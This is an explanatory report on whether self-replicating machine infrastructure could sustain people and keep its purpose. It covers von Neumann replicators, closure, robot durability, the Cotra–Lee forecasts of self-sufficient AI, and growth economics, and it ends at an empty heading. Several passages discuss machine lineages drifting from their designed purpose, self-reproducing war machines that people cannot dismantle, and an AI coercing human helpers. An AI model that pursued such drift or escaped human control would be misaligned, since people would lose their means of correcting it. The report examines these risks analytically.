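# Self-Replicating Machine Infrastructure: Whether It Could Sustain People and Whether It Would Keep Its Purpose

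## What is a self-replicating machine infrastructure?

A self-replicating machine infrastructure is an industrial system of machines that maintains, repairs and copies itself without human work. Writers on the subject usually imagine it also doing something useful, such as mining asteroids or desalinating sea water. In the most ambitious version, it supplies people with everything they need to live. Nobody has built one, but there have been small demonstrations. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reported in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that researchers had already operated replicators made of LEGO in the laboratory. An infrastructure would have to start from ore, sunlight and air instead of the finished bricks that a LEGO robot starts from.

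This report is about whether machines can keep people alive without human work, and whether they will go on doing so after many rounds of copying, when every machine in service comes from a factory that other machines built. We can learn a good deal from engineering and economics about whether such a system would run. Whether it would keep its purpose is largely a question for evolutionary theory, because things that copy themselves imperfectly can evolve.

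A replicator is a machine, or a system of machines, that makes working copies of itself. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin sort replicators by what their builders want from them. A "maker-replicator" manufactures goods as well as copies of itself, and its designers generally don't want it to ever acquire new abilities. An "evo-replicator" is built to evolve, often as a route to artificial intelligence. An infrastructure designed to feed people is a maker-replicator, and the worry is that it could accidentally become an evo-replicator.

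### A replicator can be a whole industry

A self-replicating machine infrastructure is a group of machines and facilities that can together make copies of everything in the group. No member needs to be able to copy itself, as the robot does in the popular picture of a robot building another robot. Excavators don't make excavators, for example, and the same is true of chip factories, but mines, smelters, power plants, chip factories and assembly robots could together produce every part that any of them contains.

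In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), the English writer Samuel Butler compared the reproduction of machines to that of red clover, which needs the bumblebee to reproduce but is still considered to have a reproductive system. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts that Butler likened a complicated machine to "a city or society" and asked how few machines there were that other machines had not produced.

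The key property of such a group is closure, the degree to which it makes all the parts, energy and information it needs without outside supply. Two early works of fiction show what can happen when closure is incomplete. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, but they lack the information to make their own living material. The formula is kept in a safe, and without it they will die out as the current models fail. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), a global machine houses and feeds humanity underground and repairs itself with a "mending apparatus". The mending apparatus itself falls into disrepair, and everyone who depends on the machine dies.

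Closure is never total, since every replicator uses something from its surroundings, and if the surroundings provide enough, replication becomes trivial. Freitas and Merkle give the examples of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete robot, and a page of text in a room full of photocopiers. So the claim that a system copies itself means little without a list of what it takes in. An industry that imports its chips is closer to the fuse-inserting robot than it may appear. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a case at the demanding end, which she calls self-sufficient AI: AI systems and supporting industry that could keep copying themselves if every human died.

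### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make another as complicated as itself. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) concluded that machines above some minimum complexity can make others as complicated as themselves or more so, while machines below it can make only simpler ones. This explained two observations that seemed to conflict. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it must somehow contain a full description of the product as well as the means of making it. Living things, however, reproduce without any loss of complexity, and over long periods they have become more complex.

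Von Neumann argued for this with a design. He imagined a machine afloat among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds: girders, muscle-like elements that contract, elements that weld or cut, and elements that handle signals. The machine has three working components. A constructor, A, reads the description of any object and builds that object from the loose parts. A copier, B, duplicates any description it receives. A controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. The machine also has a stored description, in effect a long punched tape. This description, including software, is the blueprint from which a replicator is built, and it is copied into the replicator's offspring.

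Write M for the three components together and φ(M) for the blueprint of M. Reproduction then runs as follows.

1. At the start there is one machine with its blueprint: M + φ(M).
2. The controller starts the copier, which turns one blueprint into three: M + 3φ(M).
3. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one blueprint, uses it up and builds a second machine: 2M + 2φ(M).
4. The controller attaches a blueprint to the new machine and cuts it loose. There are now two complete replicators, each M + φ(M).

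In the original lecture, the copier made only two blueprints, which left the parent without one and unable to reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's manuscripts after his death, pointed out that making a third copy fixes this.

The description φ(M) covers only the constructor, copier and controller. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The machine uses the same tape once as instructions and once as plain data. This answers an old objection that no machine could carry its own description, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

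Von Neumann had the copier work from a blueprint because a blueprint doesn't change while it is being copied. If the copier inspected the machine instead, it would have to prod each part to find out what that part does. Prodding a working machine sets off reactions elsewhere in it, so the original would change during the copying.

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, have since shown that computing power cannot replace this arrangement. They constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule) that can run any computer program but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. Its computing elements halt whenever they meet a cell that another element has marked. This blocks the transfer of information between elements, which a replicator needs to pass on its blueprint.

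### What a copy inherits

A copying error is any difference between a copy and its original, and it is heritable if later copies inherit it. For example, if an error changes the length of the arm in a robot's blueprint, the next robot will have the wrong arm. The robots after it will too, because the copier also duplicates the altered blueprint. A dent in a robot's arm is not passed on, because the next robot's arm is made from the blueprint.

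Von Neumann also asked which errors a line of machines could survive. He added a fourth component, D, which plays no part in reproduction, to the three that do, A, B and C. A random error in the blueprint for A, B or C will most likely leave the next generation unable to reproduce, so the error is passed no further. If the error is in the blueprint for D, the machine can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit the altered component, D′, in place of D.

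In an infrastructure built to support people, D is the farms, water plants and clinics that support them. The system could lose or alter these and still copy itself, while errors in its reproductive machinery tend to eliminate themselves. This is a reason for concern, but a limited one, because von Neumann's model assumed free and plentiful parts and left out energy. The model shows that a change in D can persist, but not whether machines with D′ would become common.

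Damage to a machine can also become heritable. A damaged copier may write errors into every blueprint it handles, and later generations inherit them. Machines that learn could also pass on what they learn. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin consider a parent that copies the state of its control system, after a lifetime of experience, directly into its offspring. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes, but machines could pass on everything they learn, good or bad, as part of the blueprint.

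### The conditions for natural selection

A lineage is a replicator and all the copies descended from it. Selection is the spread of heritable traits whose bearers leave more copies. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions and stressed that they apply to any entities and any mechanism of inheritance.

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variation be heritable, and that the variants reproduce at unequal rates. In a network of factories that each build further factories, for example, a copying error might delete a final inspection from one factory's control software. This variation is heritable if every factory built from the altered blueprint also skips the inspection. If an ordinary factory takes 100 days to build another and an altered one takes 90, then starting from one of each, there will be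 512 ordinary factories and 1,024 altered ones after 900 days.

Nothing in that example is scarce, but natural selection does not require a struggle over limited resources. Lewontin illustrates this with two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. Abundance would therefore not protect a machine economy from selection, though it would soften the result, because the 512 ordinary factories are still working. Once ore or energy runs short, the faster lineage can crowd them out.

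Natural selection does not require living things. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube with the necessary enzyme and raw materials. With a chemical inhibitor present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0 minutes, so the mutant took over. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Because a heritable difference that gives no advantage in one environment can determine which variant takes over in another, it is hard to certify a blueprint as safe by testing it in one set of conditions.

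Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. In one mould that Lewontin discusses, a mutant particle displaces the normal kind inside the cell, but a cell containing only mutants dies. The machine equivalent would be a program that spreads through a factory's computers by taking up their processing time. It would outcompete other programs, but factories without it would build faster. All of this assumes fairly accurate copying. Beyond the error threshold, the error rate at which selection can no longer preserve a blueprint of a given length, lineages decay.

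### Motives, and four things that look like a change of motive

A motive here means a disposition that steers a machine towards an outcome even as circumstances change. A machine need not be conscious to have one. For example, a robot has a motive to recharge if it tries another road when its usual one to the charging station is blocked, and waits by the door when the station is shut. A truck rolling downhill has no motive to reach the bottom, because it does not adjust its course when something is in the way. Goal drift happens when a lineage of machines comes, over time, to work towards something other than what its designers intended.

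Not every failure to serve people is goal drift. Take a town whose machine-run water supply falls by a tenth over fifty years.

Pumps in the network may come to deliver less than they once did for any of four reasons. The first is wear. Seals degrade and pipes clog with scale, but a new pump made to the same blueprint delivers the full flow, so better maintenance fixes the problem. The second is random drift in the blueprint. A copying error might produce a weaker pump that gives the factories making it no advantage, but becomes the standard model because a landslide happens to destroy the factories making the better one. Drift matters most when there are few factories. The third is selection. If the weaker pump takes less steel, factories that make it have more left for building new factories, and they multiply faster than the rest. Restoring the old blueprint would help for a while, but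 selection would then favour the next design that saved steel. The fourth is deliberate redesign by the machines. Their planning software may have compared several models and chosen a smaller one, perhaps for a good reason. Redesign needs no copying error or long run of generations, and it can change every pump in the network at once.

None of these by itself gives the system a new motive. A pump with a narrow outlet delivers less water, and widening the outlet fixes the problem. But if the control system responded to the wider outlet by running the pump for fewer hours, and to a rule about hours by lowering the pressure, it would be steering towards saving its resources whatever people did about it. Selection and redesign could both plausibly create such a disposition, since each can favour whatever reliably produces a result. Wear and drift could create one only by luck.

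### From Butler to Farmer and Belin

Butler had reached the central difficulty by 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler proposed that people were creating their own successors. The letter is half joking and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, but its reasoning is careful. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to feed them, mend them and produce their young. That dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, and people were moving them toward that out of self-interest. Butler also observed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. Both safeguards, dependence and human choice, weaken as machines approach closure. In about 1867 the economist Alfred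 Marshall took the idea further in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club. He suggested that if machines made others like themselves, with slight accidental variations, they would undergo natural selection, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest.

Von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949 replaced these speculations with a mechanism but left the question of evolution open. He thought nobody could settle whether machines would evolve to be more efficient until someone defined efficiency properly.

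In the essay *Artificial Life* (1990, printed in 1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve. They expected economic incentives to make this unavoidable and the change to be fast, because conscious design would replace random guessing. People already revise the blueprints of cars from one model to the next, and Farmer and Belin expected that products would come to control their own blueprints. They had reservations about software, noting that random changes to the computer viruses of the day almost always destroyed them.

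Their darkest warning was that once self-reproducing war machines were in place, people might agree to dismantle them but be unable to do so. Such machines could be out of control without having evolved, while still serving exactly the purpose their designers had given them.

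## Could machines maintain and rebuild themselves without people?

The world's industry already makes every kind of part in every machine it uses, but it still needs people to drive the trucks, repair the pumps and remember which valves tend to stick. Engineers who design self-copying factories have mostly tried to remove the need for people by making the industry very small, so that a few machines could make and repair everything in it. AI forecasters have mostly asked when robots and software could take over the jobs in the world's existing industry.

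### Closure of matter, energy and information

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, starting from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would strip-mine the surrounding soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and workshops would turn those into parts and then into machines (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). The team assumed that a seed could produce its own weight in equipment every year.

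*Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the chapter that sets out the design, treats closure of matter, energy and information separately. A factory that can't make ball bearings lacks closure of matter, one that can't power its own furnaces lacks closure of energy, and one that needs instructions from an engineer on Earth whenever a drill jams lacks closure of information. The factory must also make parts as fast as they wear out. If ten bearings wear out each week and it makes only nine, it will eventually run short.

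A factory's list of parts may never be complete, because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds, on average, r new kinds to the list. The new parts need machines too, so the list grows to 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …), which equals 1,000 / (1 − r) when r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the final list has 2,000 kinds of part, and if r is 0.9, it has 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Using the same few screws, motors and bearings everywhere keeps r low. The NASA team thought a complete list was possible, since the machines of Earth's industry make one another, but they didn't know how short it could be.

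### The last few per cent

Studies reviewed by the NASA team estimated that manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96% closure. Engineers call the missing parts "vitamins", and the usual examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Vitamins are light, so a lunar factory could import them cheaply, but a percentage by weight doesn't reflect how hard they are to make. A chip weighs a few grams but may take more kinds of equipment to make than the rest of a robot. A bearing has to be rounder and smoother than almost anything else in a machine, and the grinder that makes it needs good bearings itself.

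Rare ingredients cause a similar problem, which the NASA team measured. For each chemical element, the soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93%. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so machinery that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. The same soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If the machinery is just 1% copper, it needs about 750 kg.

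The scarcest ingredient therefore determines how much soil must be dug. A factory made of the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of itself. The team's own design used only 18 elements and would need 45 kg. Either factory could reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kg, so most of the digging would be for the last 10%. These numbers don't apply to Earth, where water has concentrated many metals into ores, but an industry on Earth still has to find, separate and purify every rare ingredient it uses.

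### A factory without chips

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent more than a decade trying to eliminate those last few per cent through design. Ellery (2016) argues in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that a self-copying factory needs nearly 100% closure and can reach it only by using fewer materials, fewer kinds of part and fewer processes. A modern chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes, so Ellery leaves it out, which rules out modern computers and efficient solar cells. His design uses vacuum tubes instead, which need little more than tungsten, nickel, glass or ceramic, and insulated wire. The same electric motor, in different arrangements, drives the wheels, drills, pumps and 3D printers.

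Even this stripped-down design needs a "vitamin", a material it must import. To measure force, a robot can use quartz, which the Moon lacks, so the factory would have to grow it from silica at high pressure with a sodium compound. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so both would come from Earth as salt. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, notes that the factory would recycle the salt, but each new factory would still need a supply. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, treat the salt as an off-switch, since withholding it would prevent new factories from being completed.

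Ellery's group has made some of the parts and materials that a self-replicating factory would need. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (Ellery, 2024) reports 3D-printed electric motors and describes a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing in the laboratory. The motors and wire are an advance on paper designs, but they are a long way from a factory. The best-known machine that partly copies itself, the RepRap 3D printer, makes some of its own plastic parts but none of its motors, metal rods or electronics.

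Leaving out chips limits how intelligent the machines can be. Ellery built a controller from two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles. Ellery and Eiben note that a modest processor has about 2,200 logic gates and a modern computer about 500 million, and that a conventional computer made of vacuum tubes would be very large. A factory without chips might copy itself, but it couldn't run the AI models that people now hope will diagnose faults and plan repairs. Infrastructure that relies on those models has to include a chip factory.

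### The loop through the chip factory

A robot that services equipment in a chip factory, or "fab", has a chip as its controller, which will eventually need replacing. The fab makes chips by etching circuits into thin wafers of silicon, and the supply of wafers begins with very pure quartz from a few specialised mines. To print the circuits, the fab needs lithography machines, whose lenses, light sources and pumps come from other factories. The mines, the fab and all those suppliers need electricity, and therefore power stations, cables and transformers. All of this equipment breaks down, and without people it can be repaired only by robots, which need chips themselves.

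A loop like this can run for a long time, but it may be hard to restart. Suppose 2% of the robots lose their controllers each month and the warehouses hold enough spare chips for six months. If a fault stops the fab for five months, the spares will last. By the end of a two-year stoppage, about 30% of the robots will have stopped working, including some of those needed to repair the fab. Human technicians don't need new chips from the factory they are repairing, which is an underrated reason why today's industry recovers from breakdowns. A machine industry could get some of the same protection from large stocks of spares and from several fabs that don't share suppliers.

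### Two forecasts

Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made a forecast about this loop in January 2026. She thought that self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself with no humans alive, might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Her definition requires the machines to be in place as well as capable, so AI systems that could run power stations would not count if people still did that work. It does not require the machines to feed or house anyone.

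The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, although they already worked well then. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

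Cotra expects the AI industry to automate faster than the lunch-delivery business because it is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. It is also already short of chips, so every firm in its supply chain has a reason to automate. She doubts adoption would lag more than a couple of years behind the technology. She also thinks very capable AI might bypass robots by inventing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common elements. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

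### Asking language models instead

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies, compiled with ChatGPT's help, that AI systems would need to survive without people, such as self-repair, energy supply, sensing, spare parts and ethical judgement. Yamakawa then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century) in four situations: with people helping on the spot, with people helping remotely, with no help on Earth, and with no help in space.

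Yamakawa ran the exercise five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. In four runs, the difficulty ratings rose steadily as human help decreased. Self-replication, obtaining resources and ethics were rated among the hardest items. With full human support, the ratings corresponded to several decades of work. For the scenario on Earth without human help, the ratings in two runs corresponded to a century or more for many of the technologies, and in two others to several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics.

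In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order, rating the technologies hardest with full human support and easiest with no help in space, where most scored 2.5, or a few decades. Yamakawa offers reasons why this might be right, including plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations. A simpler explanation is that the method is unreliable, since the same model had given the opposite answer in the previous run. Agreement among the other four runs is also weak evidence, because the models had learned from much the same texts. The English version of the ChatGPT prompt also uses identical wording for the two situations without human help, so it is unclear what the difference between their ratings means.

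Yamakawa warns against putting much trust in the predictions, but notes that human forecasts often lack clear reasoning too. The list of technologies is more useful than the dates. A system that lacks one of the essential technologies isn't self-sustaining, however good it is at the rest, so an average rating is a poor guide to when the whole system would work.

### How many robots, and how good?

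Cotra and Lee agree that if robots with bodies as good as ours were already in production and output were doubling every year, it would be fairly easy to predict when there would be enough of them. They disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to base such a prediction on.

The number of humanoid robots is certainly growing. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year before, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives global estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 for the same six months, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 for Chinese firms alone. A second Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000, but its report did not disclose how it counted,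 according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

If the true figure for 2026 is about 50,000 and output doubles every year, close to IDC's projection up to 2030, the world would have built about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036. That would match Lee's lower figure on roughly Cotra's schedule, but only if the robots can do the work and don't wear out first.

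Few of these robots do industrial work so far. Cheng (2026), in *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标* ("2,000 hours without failure becomes a hard target"), cites a Chinese research institute's breakdown of shipments in the first half of 2026. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers. About 13%, or fewer than 3,000 robots, went to manufacturing, and about 5% to warehousing.

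Cotra thinks these robots are limited mostly by their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee is more concerned about their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and he doubts that any robot on sale comes close. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, suggested that robot hands might use other sensors in place of a human sense of touch, just as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for weak cameras. Public demonstrations don't settle the matter, because a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

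### Hands that last a month

Lee's argument about durability is better supported. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, and says nobody could afford to run it, however clever it was. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板* ("The weak point of humanoid robots is their lifespan"), reports a similar problem. A manager at a Chinese robot company told Peng that some of the robot hands it had bought broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. The maker, Inspire Robots, called the case unrepresentative and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in load tests.

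The warehouse-robot company Geek+ gave Peng a more typical figure. Its robots grasp objects 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, and hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that rate, a hand lasts one to two months and would need replacing six to twelve times a year. Inspire shipped a little over 10,000 hands in 2025, enough to keep one working hand on each of about 800 to 1,700 robots for a year.

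Durability matters even more when robots have to make their own replacements. A population of robots can sustain itself only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to build a new one. Suppose building one robot takes 3,000 hours of robot work, including mining, smelting, chip-making and assembly. If robots last 2,000 hours, their numbers will shrink, but if they last 30,000 hours, they can replace themselves with a tenth of their time and spend the rest on other things, such as growing food. In *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, Ellery (2025) uses a similar ratio of physical output to input as a basic test of any self-copying design.

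Breakdowns that robots can repair are much less serious. Cheng reports that the city of Beijing wants humanoids to average more than 2,000 hours between failures by 2028, with a design life of over five years. If a million robots working around the clock just met the first target, they would have 500 breakdowns an hour. If each repair took another robot four hours, 2,000 robots, or 0.2% of the total, would be busy with repairs at any moment. Repairs would therefore take up little of the robots' labour, provided that robots can find the fault and the right part is in stock.

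Robot hands also involve a trade-off between skill and durability. Geek+ told Peng that two-fingered grippers last well but can't handle the variety of goods in a large warehouse. The company has settled on three fingers, which leave room for sturdier motors and cables. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. A self-maintaining industry could go further and design its equipment from the start for robots to service.

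### Odd jobs and know-how

Even very good robots would have to be in the right places. Lee lists jobs such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. Machines may do 99% of such a job, but someone has to be on site for the rest. Specialised robots can prolong this need for people. If a machine bolted to the floor does nearly all of a task cheaply, a company has little reason to buy a humanoid for the remainder when it can hire a person. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program computers together.

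People contribute some knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers know the settings that keep particular machines running. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will rediscover the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

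Experience with AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, gives some support to both. Its robots entered a tablet factory in Nanchang in December 2025. Peng reports that the company was confident beforehand and then had to fix dozens of problems with software, hardware and communications. It had also sent a newly hired quality engineer to live at a parts supplier for more than three months. But by October 2026, according to Gasgoo, the robots were covering the factory's whole inspection line at its normal pace. People, rather than the robots, had solved the problems within a year.

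According to Freitas and Zachary, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant in 1980 where industrial robots would make other industrial robots with only 100 human supervisors. FANUC expected that within five years the plant would need less than a tenth of the usual workforce for its output. Such a plant would reach only the first stage of replication as the NASA team saw it, in which robots assemble copies of themselves from parts that somebody else supplies. In later stages, the robots would have to make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore.

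Ellery's 2016 paper explains that automated "lights-out" factories, which run without workers, control their surroundings to reduce surprises. That is easier on an assembly line than in a mine or on a power line after a storm, so one factory's success in running unattended is limited evidence that a whole industry could do the same.

Neither Cotra nor Lee had figures on how automated chip fabs are. Lee supposed that machines already do most of the routine work and that staff mostly fix the machines, though he said he didn't know the industry well. If he is right, the remaining jobs are hard to automate, because they require manual skill and unwritten knowledge to deal with unusual faults. Cotra wanted someone to find out how automated the work is at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and in the power industry.

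### How many people would still be needed?

Machines could become nearly independent long before they become fully independent. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which AI systems do all the thinking and direct a small human workforce. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them, so they would need no special training. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

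Cotra and Lee differ on how small the human workforce could be. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the work the robots can't. Lee thinks this is far too few people because the odd jobs are so varied and widely scattered, and he guesses the number would be between millions and hundreds of millions. The number matters for safety because an AI system that needed only a thousand helpers might find enough willing people or coerce others into helping.

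The number of people a system still needs also matters for an infrastructure meant to support people, since many would be available to help. If a system fed and housed a billion people and needed a million of them to run it, it would fall short of full closure, but 999 people in every thousand would be free of that work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of production, count the people it cannot do without, and track that number over time.

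## How much could an automated economy produce for people?

The amount machines could provide for people depends on what share of their output must go into replacing the machines. That share also determines how fast an industry can grow, and several researchers have used it to estimate what a fully automated economy could do.

### An economy with one good

Economists often begin with an imaginary economy that has only one good. People can either consume it or use it as equipment to make more, much as farmers can eat grain or plant it. Suppose each unit of equipment produces 0.9 units a year, while a tenth of it wears out. If people consume nothing and reinvest all output, the stock grows by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per unit a year. This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow. Each new unit is used at once to make more, so the growth compounds, and the stock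 doubles in ln 2 / 0.8 = 0.87 years, or a little over ten months.

If people consume a share c of the output, the growth rate falls to

g = 0.9 × (1 − c) − 0.1

| Share of output going to people | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 22% | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 44% | 0.40 | 21 months |
| 67% | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| 86% | 0.03 | 23 years |
| 89% | 0 | never |

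An economy that has stopped growing needs a ninth of its output for replacements, and the rest can go to people. Even if it grew 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now, people could have 86% of its output.

The von Neumann rate also indicates how much equipment it takes to support people. At a rate of 0.8 with no growth, each unit of equipment produces 0.8 units a year for people, so they need a stock worth 1.25 years of their consumption. If the rate were 0.4, they would need a stock worth 2.5 years. A low rate makes the system bigger and slower to build, but the system can still support people once it exists.

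### From one good to four hundred industries

A real economy makes many goods, and its industries have to grow together. Suppose that for every nine machines building machines, one more has to generate their electricity. Ten machines then yield 8.1 new ones a year instead of 9, and the growth rate falls from 0.8 to 0.71. To grow this fast, the economy has to keep the nine-to-one ratio, because extra generators would waste electricity and too few would leave some builders idle.

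Input-output tables make this sum possible for a whole country. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

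x = Ax + Dx + gBx

For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it must own. The last term is the new equipment growth requires. Only one mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output above zero, and the value of g for that mix is the von Neumann growth rate.

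In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate for an American economy without human workers. Binder used the 2017 tables for 398 industries and official figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. The rate would be 0.85 a year if robots and AI cost nothing and every plant ran around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. Binder calls running plants this way "emergency utilisation" because industry has done it in wartime.

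Binder added two more industries to the tables to account for the cost of robots and AI. One makes robot bodies for $30,000 each. A robot working almost nonstop at $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The other industry runs data centres, where one server runs the AI for more than a hundred workers. With these costs included, the growth rate is 0.788 a year, close to that of the one-good example.

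Nobody has built a robot industry like this, so Binder based the list of inputs on those of existing industries, mainly machinery, electronics and vehicles. Durability matters a great deal because a robot that wore out after two months, as some robot hands do now, would spend about two-thirds of its life producing enough to replace itself.

The cost of enough computing to match a human brain is even less certain. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 calculations a second might be enough, but the plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. Making both robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive lowers the rate to 0.46, but this tests only a small part of that range. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a simpler model that is more sensitive to this estimate. In that model, if matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the economy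 would have to reinvest everything to grow by 30% a year at the chip prices of the time. Chips have been getting cheaper, which reduces the reinvestment needed.

### Delays, ore and oil

The basic calculation assumes that new equipment starts work the moment it leaves the factory. In the one-good example, a half-year delay changes the equation to g = 0.9 × e^(−0.5g) − 0.1, which gives a growth rate of about 0.58 per year. Binder's full model gives the same rate when all equipment and buildings arrive half a year late. Delays do more harm in a fast-growing economy because the materials tied up in an unfinished building could otherwise have been used to produce more equipment.

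| Change to Binder's central case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| All equipment and buildings arrive half a year late | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Mining and drilling need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Mining and drilling need ten times the equipment | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Nuclear plants supply all the energy | 0.50 | 17 months |
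| Solar panels with four-hour batteries supply all the energy | 0.45 | 18 months |

A growing economy uses up its best deposits first. Copper miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and dig ore with about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would be mining ore with 0.25% copper, and one ten times the size, 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it would take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Binder finds that declining deposits of all the metals together would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is such a small part of the economy.

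Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. The economy would probably have to run on electricity from solar or nuclear power, and would then take about a year and a half to double. That estimate is optimistic for solar because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which can't keep factories running all night.

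Better production methods would raise the growth rate. Binder's main calculation keeps the methods of 2017, which suit expensive human workers. When he removed offices and drivers' cabs, gave every plant some of the efficiency of the best ones, and allowed cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, the rate rose to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some of the best methods were old. For example, a steel mill of 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern mill, which is more economical when cheap robots replace the workers. This estimate is less certain than the main one because it assumes that methods from different decades can work together.

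### What the calculation assumes

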